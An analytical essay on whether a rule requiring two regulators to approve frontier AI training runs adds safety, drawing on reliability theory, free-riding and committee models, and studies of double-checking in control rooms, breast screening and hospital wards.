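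Designers may also share assumptions about what conditions are normal. Engines built to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds are vulnerable to a 20-pound swan, however much their designs differ. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

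Two AI regulators could miss the same dangers if they check applications against the same list of known hazards. Neither is likely to notice a danger that isn't on the list, even if one is a national agency and the other is an international body with staff from many countries. Because the two regulators seem independent, two clean reports will look like stronger evidence than they are.

### Reviewers who use different methods

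Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so that what is difficult for one is equally difficult for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let each team use a different method. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB, and the joint failure rate becomes

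*J* = *mA* × *mB* + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same cases. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, in which case two reviewers can, in theory, do better than independent ones.

Imagine that dangerous runs come in two equally common kinds. One might involve help with making weapons and the other an AI system that evades its operators' control. A reviewer using method A misses 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second, while a reviewer using method B misses 19% of the first and 1% of the second. Each misses 10% overall. If both reviewers use method A, *J* is 1.8%. If one uses each method, *J* is only 0.19%, about a fifth of what independent errors would give, and ρ is about −0.09. (With miss rates of 10%, ρ can't go below about −0.11, because at that point *J* is already zero.)

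Real cases of negative correlation are hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller looked for it in data from two experiments. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in one where the researchers had deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

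But different methods can help without going that far. If two methods are equally good overall, using both should beat using either one twice, unless exactly the same cases are difficult for both. This is a reason for the international body to do a different kind of review instead of repeating the national one.

The condition that the methods be equally good matters. Suppose the second reviewer switches from method A to one that misses 60% of the first kind of danger and 20% of the second. The new method does better on the second kind, where A is weak, than on the first, but *J* rises to 2.2%, compared with 1.8% when both reviewers use A. A second regulator chosen only for being different could therefore add less safety than one that competently uses the same method as the first.

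### How many reviewers a panel is worth

One way to describe correlated reviewers is to ask how many independent ones they are worth. If *n* reviewers each have the same miss rate and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same group tend to give similar answers, so a large sample can contain less information than its size suggests. Two reviewers with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.33 independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a panel of any size counts as no more than two independent reviewers.

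Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to an earlier study of language models used as judges of other models' output. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. The judges were scoring text, not conducting audits, so this figure may not apply to safety reviews. Still, it suggests that using models from different companies does little to make their judgments independent, and two regulators that both rely on AI tests might have the same problem.

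The effective number compares panels by how much their average verdict would vary, but how well a two-approval rule works depends on the chance that both reviewers miss the same dangerous run. If we treat two reviewers with a miss rate of *m* = 10% and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 as 1.33 independent ones, we calculate a joint miss rate of 0.1 to the power 1.33, or 4.6%, when the correct rate is 5.5%.

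The formula can be badly misleading for larger panels, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. In the example of the file that hides the hazard in 5% of dangerous cases, ρ is 0.47. Reviewers with complete files would have the same ρ and the same 10% miss rate if they found 19% of dangerous runs difficult and each missed 53% of those and none of the others. A pair of them would do as well as a pair with the incomplete file, and ten reviewers have an effective number of 1.9 in both cases. But if all ten must approve, they miss 5% of dangerous runs when the file is incomplete and only 0.03% when it is complete.

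Anyone who wants to strengthen a two-approval rule by adding a third or fourth approval needs to know why the first two reviewers miss the same dangerous runs. More reviewers can help when a danger is hard to spot, provided each has a fair chance of spotting it, but not when they all lack the information needed to recognize it.

### What agreement between reviewers shows

How often the two regulators agree is easy to count, but it isn't enough to estimate ρ because it also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous runs will agree on 82% of them, nearly always because both were right. Two reviewers who each miss 30%, with ρ = 0.5, will agree on only 79%, even though their errors are much more closely linked.

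A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the second regulator is copying the first, or that both are right. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments for accepting an answer as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, because a mistake that both programs made could go unnoticed. Two regulators who took each other's approval as confirmation could miss a shared mistake in the same way.

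Disagreements are more informative. If both regulators use the same definition of a dangerous run and only one approves a run, one of them has made a mistake, and an investigation might find out which. But even a full record of disagreements leaves out the dangerous runs that both approved, which determine *J*. Estimating ρ requires applications for which somebody already knows the right answer.

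## Why each reviewer may take less care

Shared errors can at worst make a second approval useless, but reduced care can make it harmful. Each regulator may read the file less closely because the other will read it too. Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" for the weaker sense of duty people feel when others share a task, and "social loafing" for a measurable drop in effort. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people who shared the job of watching an automated system checked it less than people who worked alone.

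### Three ways redundancy can backfire

After the September 11 attacks, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make them less secure, through common-cause failure, "social shirking" or overcompensation.

An extra component can itself cause the fault that disables all the others. A third engine keeps an airliner flying if the other two stop, but it could also catch fire and bring the plane down. According to Sagan, Boeing weighed these risks when it gave the 777 two engines. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for the attackers, and an extra regulator's office is another place where somebody could steal the company's file.

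Sagan calls it social shirking when people do less because they expect others to make up for it. He thought the technical literature on reliability rarely examined it because engineers' backup parts are usually inanimate and unaware of each other.

Overcompensation means taking more risk in response to better protection. Sagan's main example is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two O-rings sealed the booster joint that failed, and the second was there in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had made both rings less resilient.

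The sociologist Diane Vaughan had explained the same decision differently. She argued that the managers followed NASA's established rules for acceptable risk, and that the engineers who objected lacked the data those rules required. Sagan replied that this doesn't explain why nobody pressed for more time to get the data. Both could be right, since faith in the second ring would have made getting the data seem less urgent.

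### How much shirking would cancel the benefit

In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard working alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each, three are 45% effective each, and six are 0% effective.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data establish the size of this effect or the shape of the decline. If each added guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the collapse does not occur. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

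| Guards | Each addition costs 15 points | Each addition costs 15% | Each addition costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought a proportional loss was more plausible, because people who run secure facilities around the world employ large guard forces and evidently believe that having more than a handful of guards helps. This is weak evidence, since Sagan argued that such people overrate redundancy, but Sagan's straight-line decline has no better support.

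A two-approval rule has only two reviewers, and even on Sagan's numbers a second guard helps. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer stops being useful only once both miss rates rise to the square root of the rate for one reviewer working alone. For example, if a regulator working alone would miss 10% of dangerous runs, each of the two would have to miss 31.6% before the benefit disappeared. Shared errors lower that threshold, to 17% if the error correlation is 0.5.

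Each person can also become more effective when there are more people. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected them to be more likely to fight if there were enough of them to win. A national regulator might likewise find it easier to refuse a powerful company if it expected a second body to refuse too. But Bunn also warned that hiring in a hurry leads to lower standards and less training, which is a risk in frontier AI because qualified reviewers are scarce.

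Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation where administrators keep hiring guards until security reaches the level they want. Common-cause failure, modeled as infiltrators among the guards, reduced security. Shirking alone wasted money, but administrators still reached their target. When there were infiltrators, shirking made the damage worse. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security either, but it led administrators to open more risky facilities until the system was very vulnerable to infiltrators.

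The reassuring result about shirking depends on Ghaffarzadegan's modeling assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55% of normal, so administrators can always make up for shirking by hiring more guards. With the model's assumed figures, it takes about 17 guards to do the work of 10, and expanding a force from 10 to 12 would weaken it. A government that adds only one regulator can't make up for shirking by continuing to hire.

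Real failures seldom show whether reviewers took less care or shared an error. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. But a hundred diligent reviewers could also miss an upside-down switch if they all worked from the same wrong drawing.

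### An illustration: how much care pays

Regulators could take less care without being lazy, by weighing the resources a careful review requires against the consequences of mistakes. The following example is illustrative, not an estimate for any real agency.

Suppose a regulator that puts effort *x* into an application has a miss rate of

*m* = *e*⁻ˣ

so that each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining misses. Each unit costs *c*. Let *L* be the loss the regulator expects if it approves an application without reading it, meaning what a wrong approval would cost the regulator, multiplied by the chance that the run is dangerous. A regulator working alone then chooses *x* to minimise

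*cx* + *Le*⁻ˣ

The regulator gains from more effort until *Le*⁻ˣ falls to *c*, so it stops there, with a miss rate of *c*/*L*. If *c* is a tenth of *L*, it misses 10% of dangerous runs.

Now add a second regulator, which puts in effort *y* and makes independent errors. Each regulator loses *L* only if both approve a dangerous run. The joint miss rate is *J* = *e*⁻ˣ × *e*⁻ʸ, and the first regulator minimises *cx* + *LJ*. It stops when *LJ* has fallen to *c*, so

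*J* = *c*/*L*

This is what one regulator would have achieved alone. The two might share the work equally, each missing 31.6% of dangerous runs, or one might do all of it while the other signs without reading. Either way, together they put in no more effort than a single regulator would have, and the second approval adds no safety.

The outcome is worse if the two regulators split the blame. Each then expects to lose only *L*/2 when both approve, and stops taking further care when *J* reaches 2*c*/*L*. The outcome is much better if each regulator is liable for its own misses, whatever the other decides. Each then takes as much care as it would alone, and *J* is (*c*/*L*)².

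| Arrangement | Joint miss rate | If *c*/*L* is 10% | Each regulator's miss rate, with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | *c*/*L* | 10% | 10% |
| Two, and each loses *L* if both approve | *c*/*L* | 10% | 31.6% |
| Two, and each loses *L*/2 if both approve | 2*c*/*L* | 20% | 44.7% |
| Two, each penalised for its own misses | (*c*/*L*)² | 1% | 10% |

Penalising a regulator for its own misses is harder than penalising it for disasters, because somebody has to discover that it approved a dangerous run even when the other regulator stopped the run and nothing went wrong. Achieving a 1% miss rate also takes twice as much effort as achieving a 10% miss rate.

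Real regulators are unlikely to have equal stakes. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian found that when reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the party with the most to lose relative to its costs does all the work. Reliability depends on total effort here because multiplying the regulators' miss rates amounts to adding their efforts.

The order of decisions can matter. Suppose the national regulator would accept a miss rate of 10% if it worked alone, and the international body would accept 20%. If they decide at the same time, the national regulator does the review and *J* is 10%. If the national regulator goes first and the international body can see how much work it did, the national regulator does better by skipping the review. The international body then has to do its own, and *J* is 20%. Putting the international body first would bring *J* back to 10%. Varian found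 that deciding in turn never makes such a system more reliable than deciding at the same time, and sometimes makes it less reliable.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The second regulator adds exactly nothing because, under the formula for effort, halving the miss rate always takes the same effort, whether from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) analyzes a more general case, in which every member of a team is punished if the system fails. Adding members makes the system safer only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of care is greater than 1. Roughly, each 1% cut in a member's miss rate must raise the effort needed for the next small cut by more than 1%.

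In the illustration the elasticity is exactly 1. If it were 2, a second regulator would reduce *J* from 10% to 4.6% in spite of the shirking. If it were 0.5 and both regulators took equal care, *J* would rise to 21.5%. (They could also settle into a pattern where one does everything, which would leave *J* at 10%.)

Each further reduction in the miss rate probably does take more effort, because reviewers find the obvious dangers first and are left with the subtle ones. That favours having a second regulator. But reviewers will tend to miss the same subtle dangers, which makes the assumption of independent errors harder to believe.

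The illustration also assumes that each regulator knows how careful the other is. Suppose each wrongly believes that the other still misses only 10% of dangerous runs, as it would if it worked alone. Each then thinks the remaining danger is too small to justify a review, so both approve every run without checking. Real agencies have legal duties and professional pride and wouldn't go that far, but overrating a partner is clearly more dangerous than relying on it as much as it deserves.

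### What research on committees adds

In Ting's model of redundant agencies, a second agency can help a legislature whose agencies don't share its aims. A legislature might want a second AI regulator if it suspected that the national one was too close to the industry. A second agency helps less if even one agency roughly shares the legislature's aims, and collective action problems can then make several agencies less effective than one.

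*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) studies committees whose members want the same thing but must each put effort into gathering information. They gather too little, because everyone benefits from what any one of them learns. Persico found that requiring unanimity to change the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. This condition doesn't depend on the members' preferences or on how much effort the information takes to gather, so high stakes alone wouldn't satisfy it. This is worrying for a rule that applies before training, when reviewers have no finished model to test. However, two agencies with different staff and powers only roughly resemble Persico's identical voters.

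*Decision-making in Committees*, a survey by Li and Suen (2009), explains that a committee can reduce free riding by committing to a stricter standard of evidence than it would otherwise choose. Members who lean towards approval then each have more reason to look for strong evidence, because they have agreed not to approve without it. Putting the burden of proof on the company might have a similar effect on a regulator that wants safe runs to go ahead. Committing to a stricter standard runs against the temptation for two reviewers to loosen theirs.

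Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that committees larger than the ideal size do only slightly worse than ideal ones, even though gathering information takes effort. But the members in their model have no conflicts of interest and make the best decision that their combined evidence allows, whereas two regulators who vote separately don't combine their evidence.

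These models leave out the company, which supplies most of the evidence and wants approval. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, included such a party, a lobbyist who wants a policy enacted whether or not it is good. The lobbyist gives the committee evidence, members can pay to gather more, and then they vote simultaneously. Akkar proved that no voting rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone. This member would investigate anything still in doubt, so the lobbyist provides enough evidence to make investigating unnecessary. Under any other rule, members have less influence over the result and so less reason to investigate, which means the same evidence would satisfy them too.

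Applied to training runs, the proof suggests giving the whole decision to the stricter regulator. But Akkar's lobbyist has to choose an experiment and publish whatever it finds, whereas an AI developer might leave an unfavorable result out of its file. Akkar also reports that earlier researchers found unanimity better than any other majority rule when committee members broadly agree on what they want and can't gather their own evidence. Under unanimity, the lobbyist has to convince even the member who is hardest to persuade. A two-approval rule also has this advantage, because the stricter regulator keeps its veto.

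### The second reviewer's position

Suppose the international body receives only the applications that the national regulator has approved. If 5% of runs are dangerous, and the national regulator wrongly approves 10% of dangerous runs and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, then out of 1,000 applications it approves 5 of the 50 dangerous ones and 855 of the 950 safe ones. The international body receives 860 applications, of which 5 are dangerous, or 1 in 172. If the national regulator receives ten applications a year, the international body would see a dangerous one about once every 20 years.

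The second regulator could approve, unread, all 860 files that the first approved and be right 99.4% of the time. If it read them and, like the first, misjudged 10% of the safe runs and 10% of the dangerous ones, it would refuse about 90. Only 4 or 5 of those would be dangerous, so about 19 in every 20 refusals would be mistakes, and the companies would certainly point this out.

People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Bunn argues that security is harder than it sounds partly because people become complacent about events that almost never happen. Norman describes a pilot who decided that three engines couldn't all be failing, because the chance was one in a million.

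Even a perfectly attentive second regulator would have reason to take less care. The loss *L* in the illustration includes the chance that the run is dangerous, and the first review has made that chance 8.6 times smaller. If the international body would have chosen a miss rate of 10% for unscreened files, it would choose 86% for files that have passed the first review. *J* would then be 8.6%, only slightly below the national regulator's 10%.

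The earlier approval is also evidence that a run is safe, and it can outweigh what the second reviewer finds. If the international body concludes that a run is dangerous, knowing that the national regulator concluded the opposite, and each is right 90% of the time, the two opinions cancel out and the chance of danger is back at 5%. A body that refused only runs that were more likely dangerous than safe would therefore approve every run that the national regulator had approved, whatever its own review found. Refusing would be correct if the harm from a dangerous run was more than 19 times the benefit of a safe one, which is plausible for frontier training. But the body would have to accept being wrong most of the times that it overruled the national regulator.

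Concern for reputation can produce the same deference. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2013) describes earlier research in which experts who want to look capable and who speak one after another tend to follow those who spoke first.

Deference turns one reviewer's error into a shared one. Suppose both regulators have miss rates of 10%, and the second adopts half of the first one's approvals and reviews the rest independently. Then *J*, the probability that both miss, is 5.5%, the same as for two reviewers who never defer but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

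### Pressures to take more care

A second review can also make the first reviewer more careful, because it might expose the first reviewer's mistakes. When a regulator works alone, its misses are discovered only if something goes wrong. Suppose that in the illustration each regulator is also embarrassed when it approves a dangerous run that the other one catches. If this embarrassment is half as bad for the regulator as a disaster would be, each regulator's miss rate falls from 31.6% to 17%, and *J* falls from 10% to 2.9%. This incentive disappears if nobody investigates which regulator was right, and it gives neither regulator a reason to worry about dangers that both would miss.

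In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs found that a backup can either strengthen or obscure accountability in an error-checking task. Which effect occurs may depend largely on whether people can later tell who approved what. After the blood-pressure drug Posicor led to more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out the advisory committee members who had voted for it. Midjord and colleagues argue that fear of such blame makes large committees too cautious, because one member's vote seldom changes the result but always exposes that member to blame.

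In data from 174 meetings of US Food and Drug Administration committees, Midjord and colleagues found that members of larger committees were less likely to vote for approval. But the agency sometimes invites extra specialists, and it may do so more often for difficult drugs, which could explain some of the pattern. In their model, members are too cautious about voting for approval because they fear blame. Requiring unanimity removes this excess caution if members share their information before voting, because a member who wants a drug approved must then vote for it and share the blame. Two regulators that must both approve a training run also decide by unanimity. But a regulator that fears blame can protect itself by refusing more runs, without reviewing any of them more carefully.

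Rivalry between reviewers may do more to improve how well they read. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, found that under a given voting rule a more polarised committee gathers more information. Zhao's ideal committee decides unanimously. It has one moderate member, who casts the decisive vote, and other members strongly opposed to the moderate, who supply the information. Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, likewise found that diverse preferences and rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

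Staff from rival states on an international body would have plenty of motive to look for faults in another country's training run, and also to invent them. In the models, members disagree about how to weigh the evidence on a proposal, which is a milder conflict than wanting a competitor's project to fail.

A regulator may also work harder because it thinks its partner is weak. In the illustration, if the national regulator knows that the international body misses 80% of dangerous runs, it will cut its own miss rate to 12.5%, which keeps *J* at 10%. This adjustment protects against a bad partner, but it would also undo the gain from a good one. If the national regulator wrongly thought that the body missed only 20%, it would let its own miss rate rise to 50%, and *J* would be 40%, four times what it would be with no second regulator.

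### When developers rely on the reviewers

AI developers might also take less care if they know that two regulators will check a training run. They might propose riskier runs, or spend less time looking for problems before they apply. Sagan cites research on a similar problem, which suggests that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents stopped locking the bottles away.

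If a second approval cuts the chance of a wrong approval from 10% to 1%, developers would have to propose ten times as many dangerous runs to cancel the benefit. With an error correlation of 0.5, the chance falls only to 5.5%, so 1.8 times as many would be enough. Governments could also overcompensate by allowing larger runs than they would have trusted one regulator to judge.

A second review could just as well discourage dangerous proposals, because a company that suspects a problem with its plan has less hope of getting it past two regulators and may fix the problem first. But a second review won't deter a company that hasn't noticed the problem, and that company may treat two approvals as a reason to stop looking for problems. That would be a serious loss, because its own engineers can examine evidence that neither regulator will see.

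## What studies of double-checking have measured

Psychologists and medical researchers have measured what a second checker adds in simulated control rooms, breast-screening clinics and children's wards. In most of their studies, an alarm from either person is enough, just as a refusal by either regulator would stop a training run under a two-approval rule. The share of problems that both people miss therefore corresponds to the joint miss rate, *J*.

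### Pairs who watch the same system

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) put 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant control room. Participants had to handle three tasks at once, one of which was to check an automated system's diagnoses against raw data such as temperature and pressure. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that the experimenters would evaluate only the pair's combined result.

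People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while each member of a pair checked 85. The gap widened during the 48-minute session, as people working alone checked slightly more and those in pairs slightly less. At least one member of a pair checked 125 of the diagnoses, which was not significantly more than a person working alone.

People working alone left 22% of diagnoses unchecked. Each member of a pair left 41% unchecked, and both members left the same 13% unchecked. If each member had checked as much as someone working alone, and their lapses had been unrelated, only 5% would have gone unchecked. Reduced effort therefore removed much of the possible gain, but perhaps not all of it, because an experiment this small could easily fail to detect a real improvement from 22% to 13%. The automated system never went wrong, so the experiment measured how much people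 checked but not how many faults they caught.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring*, from 2018, did count faults. Members of pairs who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer faults than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. Members of other pairs, who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment, checked about as much as people working alone, and as pairs they did better. This fits the earlier illustration, in which a second regulator helped most when each answered for its own misses, although here the prospect of feedback was enough. But the experimenters knew where every fault was, which nobody would know for a training run.

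The effect of a 25% loss depends on how good the checkers are to begin with. A regulator that catches 90% of dangerous runs when working alone would catch 67.5% after such a loss. Two regulators at that reduced rate, with independent errors, would together miss 10.6%, slightly more than the 10% that one regulator working alone misses. But if the task is so hard that a regulator working alone catches only 40%, two that each catch 30% would together catch 51%, again assuming independent errors. Loafing is most likely to cancel the benefit of a second check when a single checker would already have done well.

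### Seeing the first checker's findings

Two regulators might also work in turn, and the second may know what the first found. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the few experiments on this. In the 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, people checking a document for errors spent less time on it and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it. They did not reduce their effort when the first checker was less reliable.

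A first checker's reputation alone seems to influence the second checker less than visible evidence of the first checker's work. In experiments with simulated ultrasound images of copper parts, Bertović told some second inspectors that their predecessor was highly experienced. They found as many flaws as the others did, probably because they could see from the marks that the predecessor had caught only 66%.

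In 2022, Cymek and Manzey used the simulated chemical plant again, with a quality check that two people did one after the other. Second checkers did not reduce their effort when they did not see the first checker's ratings. When they saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less themselves and did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. In both conditions, first checkers kept up their effort and pairs found more defects than individuals.

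Blinding doesn't always prevent loafing. The partners in the 2016 experiment cut back on effort even though they couldn't see each other's findings. This may be because they worked simultaneously, though the tasks differed in other ways too. The result complicates a two-approval rule, because the simplest way to keep the second regulator from seeing the first one's decision is to send the file to both at once.

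Cymek then tried a single task, modelled on reading breast-screening X-rays. People searched blurred images for the letter E by moving a small window that sharpened whatever was under it. They had to tell the E apart from the letter F and from visual noise. Software recorded how much of each image they uncovered and for how long. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E.

In the blinded experiment, with 60 people, one person working alone found 39.8% of the targets and a pair found 70.9%. Two independent people who each found 39.8% would together find about 64% (Cymek gives 64.9%). The pairs did better than this because their members found more targets than people working alone, with first inspectors finding 50% and second inspectors 46%, although neither figure was significantly higher. Two independent people with those rates would find about 73%. There was no sign of reduced effort,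 even though everyone in a pair had heard that only the team's result would count. False alarms rose from 1.6 per person to 3.0 per pair.

In the unblinded experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks identified every target in the first three quarters of the images and none of the nine in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, first inspectors 8.9 and people working alone 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. It may be due as much to first inspectors taking extra care, because they expected somebody to see their marks, as to second inspectors taking less.

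In the last quarter, where the script had missed everything, pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for one person. Second inspectors raised only 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 3.8 for first inspectors and 1.6 for people alone. Cymek suggests that they had become more reluctant to mark anything. A second regulator with the same reluctance would refuse fewer safe runs but might also keep quiet about a real danger that the first had overlooked. The experiment showed little or no such loss, since second inspectors found 34% of the unmarked targets, about the same as people working alone.

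The experiment supports only limited conclusions because the second inspectors saw scripted marks instead of a real first inspector's marks. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, and a second inspector who noticed that might have worked harder to compensate. The pair scores combine the second inspectors' results with those of real first inspectors whose marks they never saw, so nobody in the experiment worked as half of a real unblinded pair.

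These gains contrast with older findings. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and in none of them did two people detect errors better than one. Small studies can miss a moderate benefit, as the 2016 experiment may have done. Still, nine such results are hard to reconcile with the 90% of errors that a second independent reviewer would catch in theory.

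### What two radiologists miss

Breast screening offers much larger numbers and trained professionals. In many European programmes, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Many of the cancers that both readers miss appear in later records as interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed before the next screening round.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Neither reader saw the other's decision, and either could have a patient recalled. This closely matches a two-approval rule, under which either regulator can stop a training run. The first readers caught 616 cancers and the second readers another 82. Both missed 168, of which 162 were interval cancers and 6 were found because the staff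 who took the images had been suspicious.

The first reader missed 250 of 866 cancers, or 29%, and the second caught about a third of those. If second readers had the same miss rate as first readers, the correlation between their errors was about 0.54, close to the 0.5 in several of the earlier examples. The readers were specialists who each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year and couldn't see each other's answers.

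The estimate is rough. Some interval cancers would have been invisible on the mammogram, so they were not reading errors. If half were invisible, the correlation falls to about 0.38. The count also leaves out any cancer that both readers missed and nobody diagnosed in the next two years, and including those would raise the correlation.

Double reading also raised the number of healthy women recalled from 2,312 to 2,842. That is 530 extra false alarms for 82 extra cancers, or 6.5 per cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer that the first reader found. A second reader adds more false alarms per extra cancer because the first has already found the obvious ones. But there were fewer extra false alarms than there would have been if the two readers' false alarms were independent. On the same assumption of equal readers, the correlation between their false alarms was about 0.77, higher than for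 misses.

The table compares the share of problems missed in the studies so far.

| Study | One checker | Pair | Two independent checkers, each as good as the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues, control room | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Cymek, blinded image search | 60% | 29% | 36% |
| Cymek, unblinded image search, last quarter | 64% | 33% | 41% |
| Coolen and colleagues, mammograms | 29% | 19% | 8% |

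In the first row, a miss is a diagnosis that nobody fully checked. In the last row, the single checker is the first of two readers. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a second reader as a safety net, so their data show shared error but can't show whether readers take less care in pairs.

The pairs who searched images did better than they would have if their errors were independent, while the control-room pairs and the radiologists did much worse. The control-room partners had reduced their effort. The radiologists' shortfall probably has more to do with variation in difficulty, which is likely greater among real cancers than among letters hidden in noise. Dangerous training runs surely vary in difficulty more like cancers than like hidden letters.

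The choice of second reader also matters. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, another Dutch study, adding a second radiologist and a discussion of disagreements raised average sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two of the eight radiologists, both specialists in breast imaging, accounted for 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader found. In one case, the first reader rightly suspected cancer but was overruled in the discussion. Under a two-approval rule, no one can overrule a regulator's objection, but the other regulator might still talk it out of objecting.

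### Does blinding help radiologists?

An earlier comparison from the same Dutch programme suggests that it does. When either reader could trigger a recall, blinded pairs caught 83.1% of cancers and unblinded pairs 75.5%, so *J* was 16.9% for blinded pairs and 24.5% for unblinded pairs. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) report these figures in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. They also report that blinding raised false alarms from 2.2% of women to 2.6%. The number of cancers caught at screening did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the gap in sensitivity came largely from fewer interval cancers after blinded reading, so it would be good to see the result repeated.

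Cooper and colleagues studied 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. The study found evidence that second readers copied decisions to recall a woman, but not decisions against recall. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, the second did so 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had not recalled her, the second recalled her 2.3% of the time either way.

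Second readers thus seem to have copied objections but not clearances. Under a two-approval rule, copying an objection does not affect safety, because one refusal already stops the run. A dangerous run could get through if the second regulator copied a mistaken approval, but there is no sign of such copying in the English data. The proportion of cancers caught was also almost identical, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

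This evidence has limits. In England, a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, so a lone objection has less force than it did in the Dutch programme or would have under a two-approval rule. Centres also mostly chose for themselves whether to blind the second reader. First readers recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, which could mean that the centres differed in other ways, or that first readers behave differently when a colleague will see their decision.

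The English counts give another estimate of shared error. First readers missed about 26% of cancers and second readers about 21%. The correlation between their misses was at most about 0.73, whether or not the second reader could see the first reader's decision. This figure is an upper limit because arbitrators may have dismissed some cancers that one reader had flagged. Hiding the first reader's decision does not help with cancers that are hard for everyone to see.

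Seniority affects how much one reader defers to another. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where second readers start off blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. Pairs that agreed more did not detect fewer cancers. But the study had no data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so it could not measure the misses that both readers shared, which matter most here. A new international body would presumably be the junior partner for years if the national regulator already had a staff of evaluators.

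### Double-checks on hospital wards

In children's hospitals, two nurses must often check a drug before one of them gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses on nine wards of one hospital. The observers recorded how each check was done, and a reviewer who didn't know how it was done compared the dose with the patient's records to find errors.

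Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. Only 36 of these checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, perhaps by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. The researchers call these checks "primed".

For doses that policy required staff to double-check, the check had no measurable benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without one, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Only 231 of these doses went without a complete check, so the comparison group was small and the study could have missed a modest benefit. The 36 independent checks were far too few to show whether independence would have helped.

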